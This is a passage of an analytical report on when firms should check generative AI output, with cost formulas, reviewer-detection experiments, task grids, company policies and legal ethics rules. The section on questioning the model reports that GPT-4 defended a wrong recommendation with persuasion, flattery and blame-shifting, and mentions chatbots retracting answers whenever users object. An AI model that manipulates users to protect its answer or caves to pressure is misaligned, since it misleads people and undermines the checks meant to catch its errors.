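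In the court-brief example, a checked brief would cost about 8,700 on average if reviewers caught 17% of errors, and about 5,000 if they caught 54%. A lawyer working alone costs 2,500. These detection rates are for omissions from a company profile, not errors in a brief, but they are far enough below the 79% needed to match the lawyer's cost that a firm should not assume its reviewers reach it.

The participants also seemed not to know how well they were checking. All three groups gave virtually the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, and their finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. A firm would have learned very little about the quality of these checks by surveying the participants.

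Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a similar benefit from colour-coding when people used a model to search for information. Users relied too much on the model when it was wrong, and the colour-coding helped them notice its errors and make better decisions.

### Asking the model whether it is sure

Questioning a model is a quick way to check its answer. Some of the BCG consultants did this on the brand case, in which GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand. Steven Randazzo and five co-authors later studied their conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the study followed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output by asking for justification or pointing out problems.

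Walsh also gives a total of 4,339 prompts. If the 72 had written all of them, each would have sent about 60 in less than an hour, so the total probably covers all 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the case. The figure of 244 comes from *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). On that reading, about 30% of those with access challenged the model in the conversation. The others may have checked its output against the spreadsheet or the interview notes, or not checked it at all.

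When consultants challenged GPT-4, its replies at first added statistics and analysis to support the original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, the replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the same recommendation. After more questions, they mixed appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some described mistakes as minor, and one blamed the consultant for not supplying the financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement.

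Such replies are unsurprising, because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which already contains its recommendation and the arguments for it. Asking "Are you sure?" adds no facts, so unless the consultant pastes in the overlooked passage from the interview notes, the model has little more information than it had the first time.

Asking a model to check its answer is useful only if it responds differently to right and wrong answers. If a model confirms 95% of its correct answers and 95% of its incorrect ones, its confirmation doesn't change the chance of an error, however persuasive the explanation. A retraction is equally uninformative if the model retracts its answer whenever a user objects, which is a familiar fault of chatbots.

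The evidence supports a narrower claim than the conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, one of the co-authors, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." It covers only people who checked inside the chat, and a consultant who reread the interview notes would have met no pushback from the model. The published accounts omit how many of the 72 ended up with the wrong brand and how they compared with similar colleagues who checked elsewhere. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently when challenged.

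The researchers recommend that staff check facts outside the chat and ask the model for neutral, academic replies. They also suggest that firms use separate models to criticise the first one's output. Checking facts outside the chat is sound advice however the model behaves, because a source document doesn't change when someone questions it. A second model is a weaker safeguard because it may miss the same errors as the first, and the consultants' conversations can't show whether it would have helped.

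### When the tool is usually right

People may also check less carefully when a tool seldom makes mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals do this by hiring 181 recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which candidates were good enough. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

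Chance decided whether a recruiter worked alone or with a program's recommendations. The program was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or practically always, and Dell’Acqua told recruiters which to expect. The programs were ordinary prediction software, so the experiment can't show the effect of fluent prose. It does isolate the effect of a tool's error rate. These are the results for the last 32 applications, after 12 for practice:

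| Program's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The firmest result is that recruiters with the 75% program spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% program. Recruiters with the 85% program took about as long as those with no program, so saying that the worse program made people more careful is at least as accurate as the common summary that better AI made recruiters lazy.

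The effect on decisions is less certain. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also scored accuracy on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence, and on that scale the worse program's advantage is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two programs with different words as well as different percentages. He is more optimistic about the result on time. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the good program decided worse than those with no AI, but the table shows them slightly ahead.

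Collins's other point, which matters more for firms, is that recruiters who reviewed the 85% program's recommendations did worse than they would have by accepting every one. They were right 74% of the time instead of 85%.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how this happened. Let p be the program's error rate and q the detection rate, as before, and let f be the share of its right recommendations that recruiters overruled. Then:

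Correct decisions = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pq

Recommendations followed = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p(2q − 1). For the 85% program, 0.744 − 0.739 = 0.15 × (2q − 1), so q is about 52% and f is about 22%. Recruiters caught about half of the program's mistakes but also rejected more than a fifth of its good advice, which was far more common. The same calculation for the 75% program gives a q of about 95% and an f of about 31%. These estimates are rough, since a 95% detection rate is implausibly high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. They are still consistent with recruiters distrusting the weaker program and often overruling it, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

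Checking reduces errors only if pq is greater than (1 − p)f, where p is the share of outputs that contain errors, q is the share of those that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. At p = 15% and q = 52%, checking helps only if reviewers spoil less than about 9% of correct outputs. At p = 0.5% and q = 90%, the limit is about one correct output in 220. As the tool improves, reviewers therefore need to interfere less as well as stay alert. Managers rarely count the good drafts that reviewers make worse.

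Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a less accurate AI. That wasn't true in this experiment, where blindly following the 85% program beat every combination of a recruiter and an imperfect program. His argument is stronger for work in which people have information that the tool lacks, such as what a client said on the phone. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% program and worse with the near-perfect one, apparently because they relied more on their own judgement in both cases.

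### How people respond to the errors they see

The recruiters' instructions told them the program's error rate, but most people who use a generative model have to infer it from the mistakes they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how such mistakes change people's willingness to use a tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. Their 577 participants were ordinary American adults recruited online.

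Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, a participant's best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

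The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a small gap that could be chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would discourage people more. They did find a drop in how useful participants expected AI to be, measured by a questionnaire before and after, but it was barely reflected in the bids.

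Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but only slightly. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen would have bid $0.45 after one failure in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Doubt about their own skill may explain part of the gap, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves.

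The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not whether people catch its errors. It is still relevant to checking because participants saw every failure and then a summary of the error rate. Office workers get no such summary, so they are likely to trust a model most on tasks where its errors are hardest to see.

### Accountants and confidence scores

Software can help users decide which items to check by attaching a confidence score to each one. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied how accountants use such scores. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company whose AI software sorts transactions into accounts such as travel, rent or equipment. The company's records covered hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms.

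Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff more often accepted its suggestions even when it had marked them as uncertain, according to Stanford's business school. Experience also affected which tasks accountants gave to AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, an economist's blog post, quotes figures showing that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which require judgement about income or costs that belong to a period even though no money has moved yet.

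These accountants seem to sort tasks sensibly without a policy. But the result compares groups, and it doesn't show that uncertain items were properly checked. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants still tended to accept the software's suggestions when it gave differing categories for an uncertain transaction. This worried the researchers, and 62% of the accountants they surveyed were also worried about errors.

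Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers used 12% more distinct accounts. Choi and Xie treat the finer detail as a sign of better reporting, which it may be, but a transaction can be in a very specific account and still be in the wrong one. Firms also chose whether to adopt the software, and well-run firms may have adopted it sooner. In a small randomised pilot, which is better evidence, accountants with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

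Confidence scores suit this task because the list of accounts is fixed and the software has processed many similar payments. They are less dependable for free text, such as Ahuja's summaries of long filings. Even an experienced reviewer who relied on the scores there would have spent time on the wrong claims.

### Why a careful reader still misses things

Lack of time probably contributes to poor checking in many offices, but extra time doesn't help much if people feel that the work is already done. The recruiters had only about an hour for 44 applications, but the Accenture staff had 70 hours for two summaries and still missed most omissions. The BCG consultants finished the brand case early when they had GPT-4, even though their employer did not reward speed.

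Fluent text encourages that feeling. Renée Gosline, who led the MIT side of the Accenture study, told MIT Sloan that AI tools turn slow, deliberate work such as writing and editing into something fast and intuitive. A person writing a summary has to go through the sources and notices gaps along the way. Someone editing a finished summary doesn't have to open the sources, and is less likely to do so the better the draft reads.

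A proper check can also take as long as the work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each whether they could use AI. The newsletter Second Thoughts calls the design about as rigorous as such a study can be. With the tools of early 2025, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Dubach gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer.

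These developers knew their code well and could have written the changes themselves. For them, the cost V of making the model's output acceptable was evidently greater, at least on average, than the cost C of doing the task. The headline figure doesn't separate the extra time spent checking from that spent writing prompts, waiting or repairing the code. The developers' own estimates were also inaccurate, and METR has since warned that the large speedups some of them report can be quite unreliable.

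METR (2026) repeated the exercise with late-2025 AI tools and no longer found a slowdown. The new study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits.

METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by then, perhaps by much more than these figures indicate. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The tasks most suited to AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR is redesigning its method. Together, the two studies suggest that the balance between V and C can shift within a year, and that firms need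 to check their staff's impressions of it against measured times.

### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Some errors can be caught by a check that takes much less work than the task itself. Others can be found only by redoing a good part of the work or waiting for the consequences. Most professional documents can contain both kinds.

| Output | Cheap check | What the check exposes | What stays hidden |
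|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Run automatic tests | Failures in the cases the tests cover | A misunderstood requirement, or a security flaw no test looks for |
| Monthly accounts | Compare the totals with each other and with the bank statement | Missing or mistyped amounts | A payment in the wrong category |
| Legal brief | Look up each citation | Cases that do not exist | A real case that doesn't support the point, or an unfavourable one left out |
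| List of contracts with a certain clause | Open each contract on the list | Contracts that don't belong there | Contracts missing from the list |
| Strategy memo | Compare the figures with the spreadsheet | Wrong numbers | A wrong conclusion from the right numbers |

A whole task isn't safe just because one check is easy. If accounting software books a 900 repair bill as equipment, the totals still agree, because the money left the bank and reached an account, but the profit for the year is too high. In the same way, a program can pass every test and still do something the client didn't want.

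Another advantage of easy checks is that many are automatic. A test runs the same way on the five-hundredth file as on the first, however rarely the model is wrong, so a firm doesn't have to pay anyone to stay alert. Catching hidden errors depends on human attention, which the experiments found to be unreliable.

The mix of errors also changes as models improve. Suppose that a model makes ten errors in a hundred drafts, eight easy to spot and two hidden, and that reviewers catch 95% of the easy ones and 17% of the hidden ones, the Accenture rate for omissions. They catch 79% of all errors, and about two get through, mostly hidden ones. Suppose a new version, perhaps one that searches a legal database, makes only four easy errors and the same two hidden ones. Reviewers working as before now catch 69%, because a smaller share of the errors is easy to spot. A firm could therefore find far fewer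 mistakes in review and still release almost as many as before.

A firm can sometimes make a hidden error visible by asking for a different output. For the supplier contracts, it can ask for a row on every contract in the data room, with a yes or no and the wording of the relevant clause, instead of a list of those that qualify. Counting the rows will then reveal any skipped contracts. A reviewer can also read the quoted clauses quickly, but will still need to search the contracts to find any marked "no" because the model overlooked a schedule. Accenture's blue list similarly compared the output with the prompt and printed what was missing.

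Strategic judgements are harder to put into a form that reviewers can check. Asking for the model's reasoning gives the reviewer more text to check, and a well-argued memo can support the wrong choice, as the brand case showed. A reviewer can instead reach a view from the materials before reading the model's answer, but this loses most of the time saved. That is a reason to leave such judgements to people or to use the model only for parts of them, such as the calculations.

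### People make mistakes too

Defenders of lighter checking point out that firms have always released faulty work. They are right that a model should be compared with what people achieve, which is why the cost formula for a person working alone includes hL. Unaided recruiters were wrong 28% of the time, and 15.5% of consultants without AI chose the wrong brand. A firm that rejects a model for a 5% error rate on a task its staff get wrong 10% of the time is holding the model to a stricter standard than it applies to its staff. If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, the recruiters' results suggest that firms should consider letting its answers stand.

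To apply that argument, a firm has to know the value of h for the task, and few do. The recruiters' error rate is known only because Dell'Acqua had each applicant's test score. In ordinary hiring, nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Errors that stay hidden in a model's work tend to stay hidden in a person's work too, so a firm can easily underestimate both error rates.

A model and a team of associates can have the same error rate but cause different losses. Ten associates reviewing 400 contracts will probably make different mistakes, and one of them may mention an odd clause that makes the others look again. A model that misreads a standard clause may misread it in every contract that contains it. If each misreading causes separate harm, the average loss is the same, but the firm faces a small chance of 400 claims at once instead of a small, regular number of claims.

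Supervisors also catch human errors in ways that work less well on a model. A partner can ask a junior how she arrived at a figure, and a hesitant answer is a reason to look further. When consultants questioned GPT-4 this way about the brand case, it gave fluent answers in support of the wrong brand.

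## How firms' policies sort tasks

Few firms know the error and detection rates that the cost formulas require, so they have to sort tasks by rougher criteria. Management writers have proposed grids that classify tasks by two features and give a rule for each combination. Firms' own written policies cover tools and confidential data at least as much as tasks.

### Two grids

In 2023, Marc Zao-Sanders and Marc Ramos published an early grid that sorts tasks by demand for the output and by risk, which combines how likely untruths are with how much damage they would do. A firm using it would naturally start with output that many people want and that does little harm when wrong.

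The risk axis is close to pL in the cost formulas, the average loss from using a model's output unchecked. Because it combines likelihood and damage, it hides how often a checker finds mistakes. A tagline that is wrong one time in five at a cost of 50 and a form letter that is wrong one time in 5,000 at a cost of 50,000 both lose 10 on average. But someone who checks taglines finds mistakes every day, while someone who checks the letters may never find one and will probably stop looking.

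Anand and Wu (2025), in *The Gen AI Playbook for Organizations*, published in *Harvard Business Review*, kept the consequences of errors as one axis for sorting tasks and used the type of knowledge a task needs as the other. Explicit knowledge exists in records that software can process, such as availability data or course evaluations. Tacit knowledge includes intuition, empathy and judgement that people build up through experience.

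| Zone | Cost of errors | Knowledge | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regrets | Low | Explicit | Use the model in place of people | Screening résumés, approving small expense claims, answering common customer questions |
| Creative catalyst | Low | Tacit | The model produces options, and people choose and refine | Taglines, product designs, outlines of presentations |
| Quality control | High | Explicit | The model does the repeatable part, and people check and answer for the result | Contracts, software, financial due diligence |
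| Human-first | High | Tacit | People decide, and the model gives limited support | Hiring key staff, setting strategy, handling a crisis |

To use the grid, a firm breaks jobs into tasks and places each task on it. Anand and Wu advise managers to ask where the consequences of errors are already small enough to accept, rather than when a model will match their best employees.

Tasks can be hard to place. Anand and Wu first group hospital bed assignment with résumé screening as work where mistakes matter less, but later put bed assignment in the quality control zone, with clinical staff making the final decision. Résumé screening is also a doubtful fit for the no regrets zone. A firm that overlooks a marginal candidate loses little, but the candidate loses a job, and European law classes applicant-screening software as high-risk. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson,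 2026) describes a translation company whose first attempt to use AI in recruiting failed partly because it had not accounted for bias.

### A law firm's week on the grid

Suppose a team of commercial lawyers applies Anand and Wu's grid for a week. On Monday the team meets to divide up its work, and a model transcribes the meeting and lists each person's tasks. This use belongs in the no regrets zone because someone will notice by Tuesday if the list gives a job to the wrong associate. On Tuesday the team prepares a pitch to a hotel chain. The model suggests twenty themes, and a partner picks one and rewrites it, as the rule for the creative catalyst zone recommends.

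Under the quality control rule, an associate who has the model draft a supply contract from the agreed terms must check every clause. Advising a client who faces a claim for 2 million on whether to accept an offer to settle for 600,000 is in the human-first zone, so a lawyer gives the advice and the model only helps to prepare the material.

Most of these tasks contain steps from another zone. The pitch includes a list of deals the firm has done, and a false entry could mislead the client, so the list needs the quality control rule even though the themes don't. The settlement advice contains at least four kinds of step:

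| Step in the settlement advice | Zone | How a lawyer would find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Build a timeline from 3,000 emails | Quality control | Search the emails again for missing events |
| Find judgments in similar cases | Quality control | Look up each case and read the passage cited |
| Calculate what a trial would cost on average | Quality control | Redo the sum in a minute or two |
| Judge how likely the client is to lose | Human-first | Have a second lawyer form an independent view |

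A client might have to choose between a settlement offer of 600,000 and a trial that would cost 150,000 in legal fees, plus 2,000,000 if the client lost. If the chance of losing is 40%, a trial costs 0.4 × 2,000,000 + 150,000 = 950,000 on average, and the client should settle. If the chance is below 22.5%, a trial is cheaper on average than the offer. The model will almost certainly get the arithmetic right, but the answer depends on the estimated chance of losing, which depends on things like how a nervous witness will perform in court.

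Anand and Wu expect firms to break up tasks in this way, and they suggest using a model for parts of human-first work, such as drafting interview questions for a senior hire. They offer less guidance on how this can make errors in one step as serious as errors in the work that relies on it. An email missing from the timeline could lower a lawyer's estimate of the risk from 40% to 20% and reverse the advice. Monday's meeting notes would also fall outside the no regrets zone if the client had joined the meeting and named the highest settlement it would pay.

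### The missing axis

The knowledge axis is a proxy for the model's error rate, on the assumption that models do better with explicit knowledge. That assumption is often right, but GPT-4 got the consultants' brand case wrong even though all the facts were in writing.

A bigger gap is that neither axis measures how easily a person can find the errors. Anand and Wu give contract drafting and due diligence the same rule: the model does the work and people check it. A lawyer can check a ten-page draft against the agreed terms by reading it. But if the model has searched 400 contracts for a clause, a lawyer can find the contracts it missed only by searching again. If lawyers overlook omissions as often as the Accenture reviewers did, the quality control rule protects the client from errors in the draft but does little to catch what the search missed.

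*Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) sorts chatbot work into four modes using this missing feature, how easily the user can verify an answer, along with how important it is that the answer is true. According to Isarta's *The 4 Modes of Using Generative AI to Know for Avoiding “Botshit”*, the "autonomous" mode covers low-stakes, easily verified tasks, which people can delegate and check quickly. The contract draft and the search for missing clauses fall in different places on this grid. A firm could combine the two grids by splitting the quality control zone, delegating tasks that are quick to check and keeping people on those where a proper check would take as long as the work.

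How easy a task is to verify depends partly on the tool. The assistant for debt cases at the Los Angeles court linked each finding to a passage in the file, which made dates and balances quick to confirm. A firm that changes its software may therefore have to reclassify some tasks, even if the work and the stakes stay the same.

In *Maximizing Generative AI Benefits with Task Creativity and Human Validation*, Sinha, Vracheva and Nistor (2024) sort tasks by how much creativity and how much checking they need. They predict large gains in every combination except routine work that needs heavy checking, such as compliance audits. In the cost formulas, C is high for creative work because it is slow to do by hand, so even heavy checking leaves a saving. On routine work, the checking may use up most of the saving.

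Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual, and they illustrate it with ten company cases that they classify as good or bad outcomes. In one, Mind Meld saved no time by having a model write pitches to journalists, because staff had to clean up the text. Creativity is also only a rough guide to C. A compliance audit may need little imagination and still take a team several weeks, and a model that did the first pass could save a lot of that time even if people checked every finding.

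### What written policies contain

Firms' policies most commonly start with a list of approved tools. Connor Group's *Generative AI Use Policy*, written for the staff of an accounting consultancy, approves private versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistants for sensitive data and bars staff from putting client information into anything else. The list mainly protects against leaks, and Connor Group tells staff that the private tools make the same mistakes as the public ones.

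Lists of this kind go out of date quickly. Connor Group's list still includes Bing Chat Enterprise, which Microsoft renamed in late 2023. The policy is also inconsistent. One rule forbids staff from putting any of the firm's work product into a generative AI tool, but a later passage approves a Microsoft assistant that searches the firm's own documents.

A list can also limit errors if it matches tools to tasks. Unger's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy Sample*, a template for law firms, limits ChatGPT and Perplexity to work such as letters, emails and general internet research, and lists separate legal products. The Professional Liability Fund, which provides malpractice cover to Oregon lawyers, advises firms in its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) to bar general-purpose tools from producing legal citations. The experiment that compared o1-preview with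 a retrieval-based tool supports that advice.

Bans vary in scope. JPMorgan Chase temporarily blocked its staff from ChatGPT in 2023 while it reviewed the security risks. Anand and Wu call this sensible but point out that it kept 60,000 people from experimenting. Narrower bans cover only particular uses. One Pump Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, rules out "replacing professional legal judgement" in its *Responsible AI Practices* but permits legal research and first drafts of chronologies. Texas Bar Practice's *AI Acceptable Use Policy for Law Firms* (2025), a model policy, forbids legal advice or filings without a lawyer's review, so in effect it requires checking.

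Some employers divide uses into levels and require more approval at the higher ones. Different employers can rate the same task very differently. In July 2023 the city of San José, California, prohibited staff from using generative AI for production code, translation, audio, and evaluating people or proposals, as Cities Today reported. In April 2025 San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) moved coding from prohibited to high-risk. Three months later, San Francisco's *GenAI Guidelines* (2025) listed writing and debugging code as low-risk, along with helping staff communicate with residents who speak other languages.

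The difference may come partly from definitions, because San Francisco's low-risk list covers internal work with tools the city has bought. Even so, a programmer who moved between two nearby cities could find the same task rated low-risk in one and high-risk in the other.

Whoever assigns the risk level may also have a reason to choose a low one. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), a form for state bodies, requires staff to complete its longer second part only if they rate a system moderate or high. The department limits the temptation to underrate by collecting the forms for every level and keeping the right to audit systems that staff rated low.

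A committee can make the decision instead. RPC, a law firm, sends every proposed use to a steering group, which judges it against the firm's legal duties and business aims. RPC says that "some systems will not be appropriate for certain tasks" and decides which tasks those are when it vets a system. CEDA, an Australian policy organisation, describes a similar process at KPMG Australia, where the council overseeing reviews of generative AI tools has one member from outside the firm. Committee approval suits a tool that hundreds of people will use for one purpose, but it is less practical for a general assistant, which one employee might use for thirty different tasks in a week.

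Training is mandatory at both RPC and Clifford Chance, a global law firm. Clifford Chance's software also reminds staff what they may not use a tool for when they open it, so they don't have to look up the policy, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance’s early Generative AI and Copilot journey*. A reminder at that moment seems more likely to change what people do than a course they took months ago.

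Most policies hold a person responsible for the output. At Connor Group, each employee is responsible for the accuracy of what they use, and the leaders of client projects are responsible for their teams' compliance. Clifford Chance goes further by labeling any legal output from an AI system and having a lawyer qualified in the relevant jurisdiction validate it, according to Digitalisation World's *How global law firm Clifford Chance is innovating with generative AI*. Who checks the output seems to have mattered in IG Group's experiment.

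Rules on telling clients about AI use are less uniform. The Texas model policy doesn't require lawyers to disclose internal or background tools unless they present the tools' output as original human work. *Building a Safe and Practical Law Firm Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a guide from the insurer CNA, refers lawyers to sample engagement-letter wording from two New York bar associations. Some clients set their own terms, and the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research says it has procedures for following them. A client who knows the firm is using a model can ask for more checking or for none, and may know better than the firm how much harm an error would do.

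### Sorting by task, by data or by one rule

Employers can combine these instruments into three broad approaches. San José, San Francisco and One Pump Court sort by task. Others sort mainly by how confidential the data is. GitLab is a software company that publishes its staff handbook. Its *AI tool selection* approves Anthropic's Claude for drafting and research with data in the company's "orange" class, and lists a version of GitLab's own assistant as safe for customer data. *Our generative AI and digitalisation journey*, from the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a policy that restricts the use of clients' confidential information in public tools.

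Sorting by data is easier to enforce, because a document's confidentiality class stays the same however it is used, and software can block an upload. But confidentiality is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. A press release about a company's published results contains nothing secret, so staff could write it with any tool, yet a wrong profit figure could mislead investors. The seating plan for a client's private dinner is confidential, but a mistake in it would cause only brief embarrassment.

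A third approach is to require people to check all AI output. Connor Group's rule is "Always verify the output of any AI-generated materials". Cornerstone Research gives all AI output "the same rigorous human review" as its other work. San Francisco combines this rule with risk levels, so staff must check even low-risk output.

The cost formulas partly support such a rule. In the earlier examples, checking a tagline cost 20 and saved 5.40, so an agency that checks 1,000 taglines loses 14,600. Checking a court brief cost 400 and saved 8,964, so checking two briefs would cover that loss. A firm that can't separate the two kinds of task should therefore check both.

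The main drawback is the demand on reviewers' attention. Checking 1,000 taglines takes as much attention as checking 50 briefs, and people who spend their days approving harmless text may start to approve out of habit. "Verify" can also mean anything from rereading a page to searching the original files again. The Accenture staff who missed most omissions would probably have said they had verified their summaries.

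Voyager Technologies' *AI Tools Usage Policy* tells staff to verify content before using it in production or in external communications. This more selective rule follows error tolerance more closely, because whether staff must check the output depends on who will rely on it. Its weakness is that an unchecked internal summary may end up in a client's report months later.

The Oregon fund's advice on citations is narrower but more useful than any of these general rules, because it identifies a task, a type of tool and the error to expect. A firm can write rules this specific only if it knows how its tools fail. KPMG's (2026) global principle that AI systems should perform "at the desired state of precision" within their intended scope leaves each team to decide how many errors that allows.

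### Approving every output or reviewing exceptions

A policy that requires people to check AI output must also specify how much of it they check. Pereira and colleagues at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, interviewing executives and project leaders between August 2025 and February 2026. Most of the organisations were willing to describe failures, but the researchers chose only projects that had been in use for at least three months and had delivered measurable value.

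The projects fall into three groups by how people oversaw the AI. Under escalation, the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone, and people review exceptions or a sample of no more than 20%. Under approval, a person approves every output before anyone acts on it. Under collaboration, a person and the AI work on each task together.

The median productivity gain was 71% with escalation and 30% with approval. But firms had mostly chosen escalation for high-volume work in which mistakes could be put right, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. The averages for particular functions show how much the task matters:

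| Function | Average productivity gain | Usual form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | 90% | Escalation |
| Field service | 80% | Approval |
| Customer support | 71% | Escalation |
| Clinical documentation | 66% | Approval |
| Coding | 54% | Collaboration |
| Claims processing | 50% | Escalation |

Field service and clinical documentation had larger productivity gains with approval than claims processing had with escalation. A firm should therefore not expect its gain to rise from 30% to 71% just by no longer approving each output. The figures come mainly from the organisations themselves, and they measure productivity, not how many errors each kind of oversight let through.

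One logistics company in the study was unusually explicit about tolerating errors. It received more than 100,000 invoices a year for repairs to its refrigerated trailers, by email, fax and phone, and seven people processed them. After eight weeks of work, an AI system read the invoices with 85% accuracy, and the company needed only two people for the job. When the supplier offered to improve the system, the company's president replied that "80% is perfect for us", because he wanted to clear the backlog and move staff to another bottleneck.

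If 85% is the share of invoices that were entirely right, about 15,000 a year contained an error. Seven people had handled about 14,300 invoices each, so the remaining two could redo all 15,000 by hand if they knew which ones were wrong. Otherwise, to find the errors, each would have to check about 200 invoices a day, spending under two and a half minutes on each. Escalation therefore depends on reliably identifying doubtful outputs. Some missed errors will still come to light because repair shops that are paid too little will complain, though those that are paid too much may not.

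A financial services company in the same study kept people involved in all its marketing content. The AI did about 80% of the work and staff refined the rest, which cut the time to launch a campaign from seven weeks to six hours. The head of strategy at an enterprise AI company explained why large campaigns need human review: "I cannot run a campaign with an error." Anand and Wu, by contrast, put marketing taglines in a zone where mistakes do little harm. Both views are reasonable, because a weak tagline on a list of twenty does no harm, while a wrong interest rate in a message to millions of customers could be very expensive.

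Pereira and colleagues also found that some firms keep reviewers because the law requires it, as with doctors who must approve every clinical note, or because managers fear automation even where it works. Others use reviewers to collect errors and improve the system, which doesn't require approving every output. A firm can estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample, but not by reviewing exceptions alone, because they leave out the errors that the system made with confidence.

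### How many firms have rules

A McKinsey survey cited by Pereira and colleagues comes closest to measuring how many firms have sorted their output. Among "high performers", which attribute more than 5% of their operating profit to AI, 65% had defined how and when people must validate a model's output, compared with 23% of other organisations. If one firm in ten were a high performer, the overall share would be about 27%.

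The gap doesn't prove that such rules raise profits, since well-run firms may be better both at writing rules and at making money from AI. The share of firms with any written policy is probably much higher than 27%, because a firm can tell staff to verify everything without deciding how. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, and nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, according to TechInformed. A large share of workplaces must therefore already have had some kind of policy.

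## How courts, regulators and insurers set the price of an error

Much of L, the cost of an error that nobody catches, depends on people outside the firm, although the cost formulas treat it as a fact about the task. A court can fine a lawyer for a false citation, a regulator can fine an employer for careless use of screening software, and an insurer can refuse to pay a client's claim. Courts and regulators also sort tasks themselves, and their sorting often differs from a firm's because they count harm to clients, job applicants and investors that the firm may never have to pay for.

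### A duty that varies with the task

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, writes model rules of professional conduct that most states adapt into binding ones. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. A lawyer has to check an AI tool's output, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A lawyer may also need to check less when the tool is designed for legal work or the task is limited, such as generating ideas.

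Some duties in the opinion do not vary. Lawyers may not rely on a model alone to give legal advice or negotiate a client's claim. Before they submit anything to a court, they must review it and correct errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority.

The check in the contract example is weaker than it seems. If 3% of a tool's summaries were faulty, a lawyer who tested 30 of them would find no faults about 40% of the time, and could then rely on about 12 faulty summaries in a set of 400. That many errors may be acceptable in a first look at a company's contracts, but not in a promise to a buyer about what they contain.

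It is also doubtful that citations from legal tools can be checked more lightly. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction over a motion with eight fake citations. According to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), they came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Magesh and Surani also found that such tools hallucinate.

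A critic in the National Law Review objects to the ABA's guidance and to a Mississippi ethics opinion that tells lawyers to "trust but verify", arguing that lawyers should not start by trusting tools known to invent authorities. That is good advice for legal research, but it would waste time on a list of possible questions for a witness, where the lawyer can drop the bad ones.

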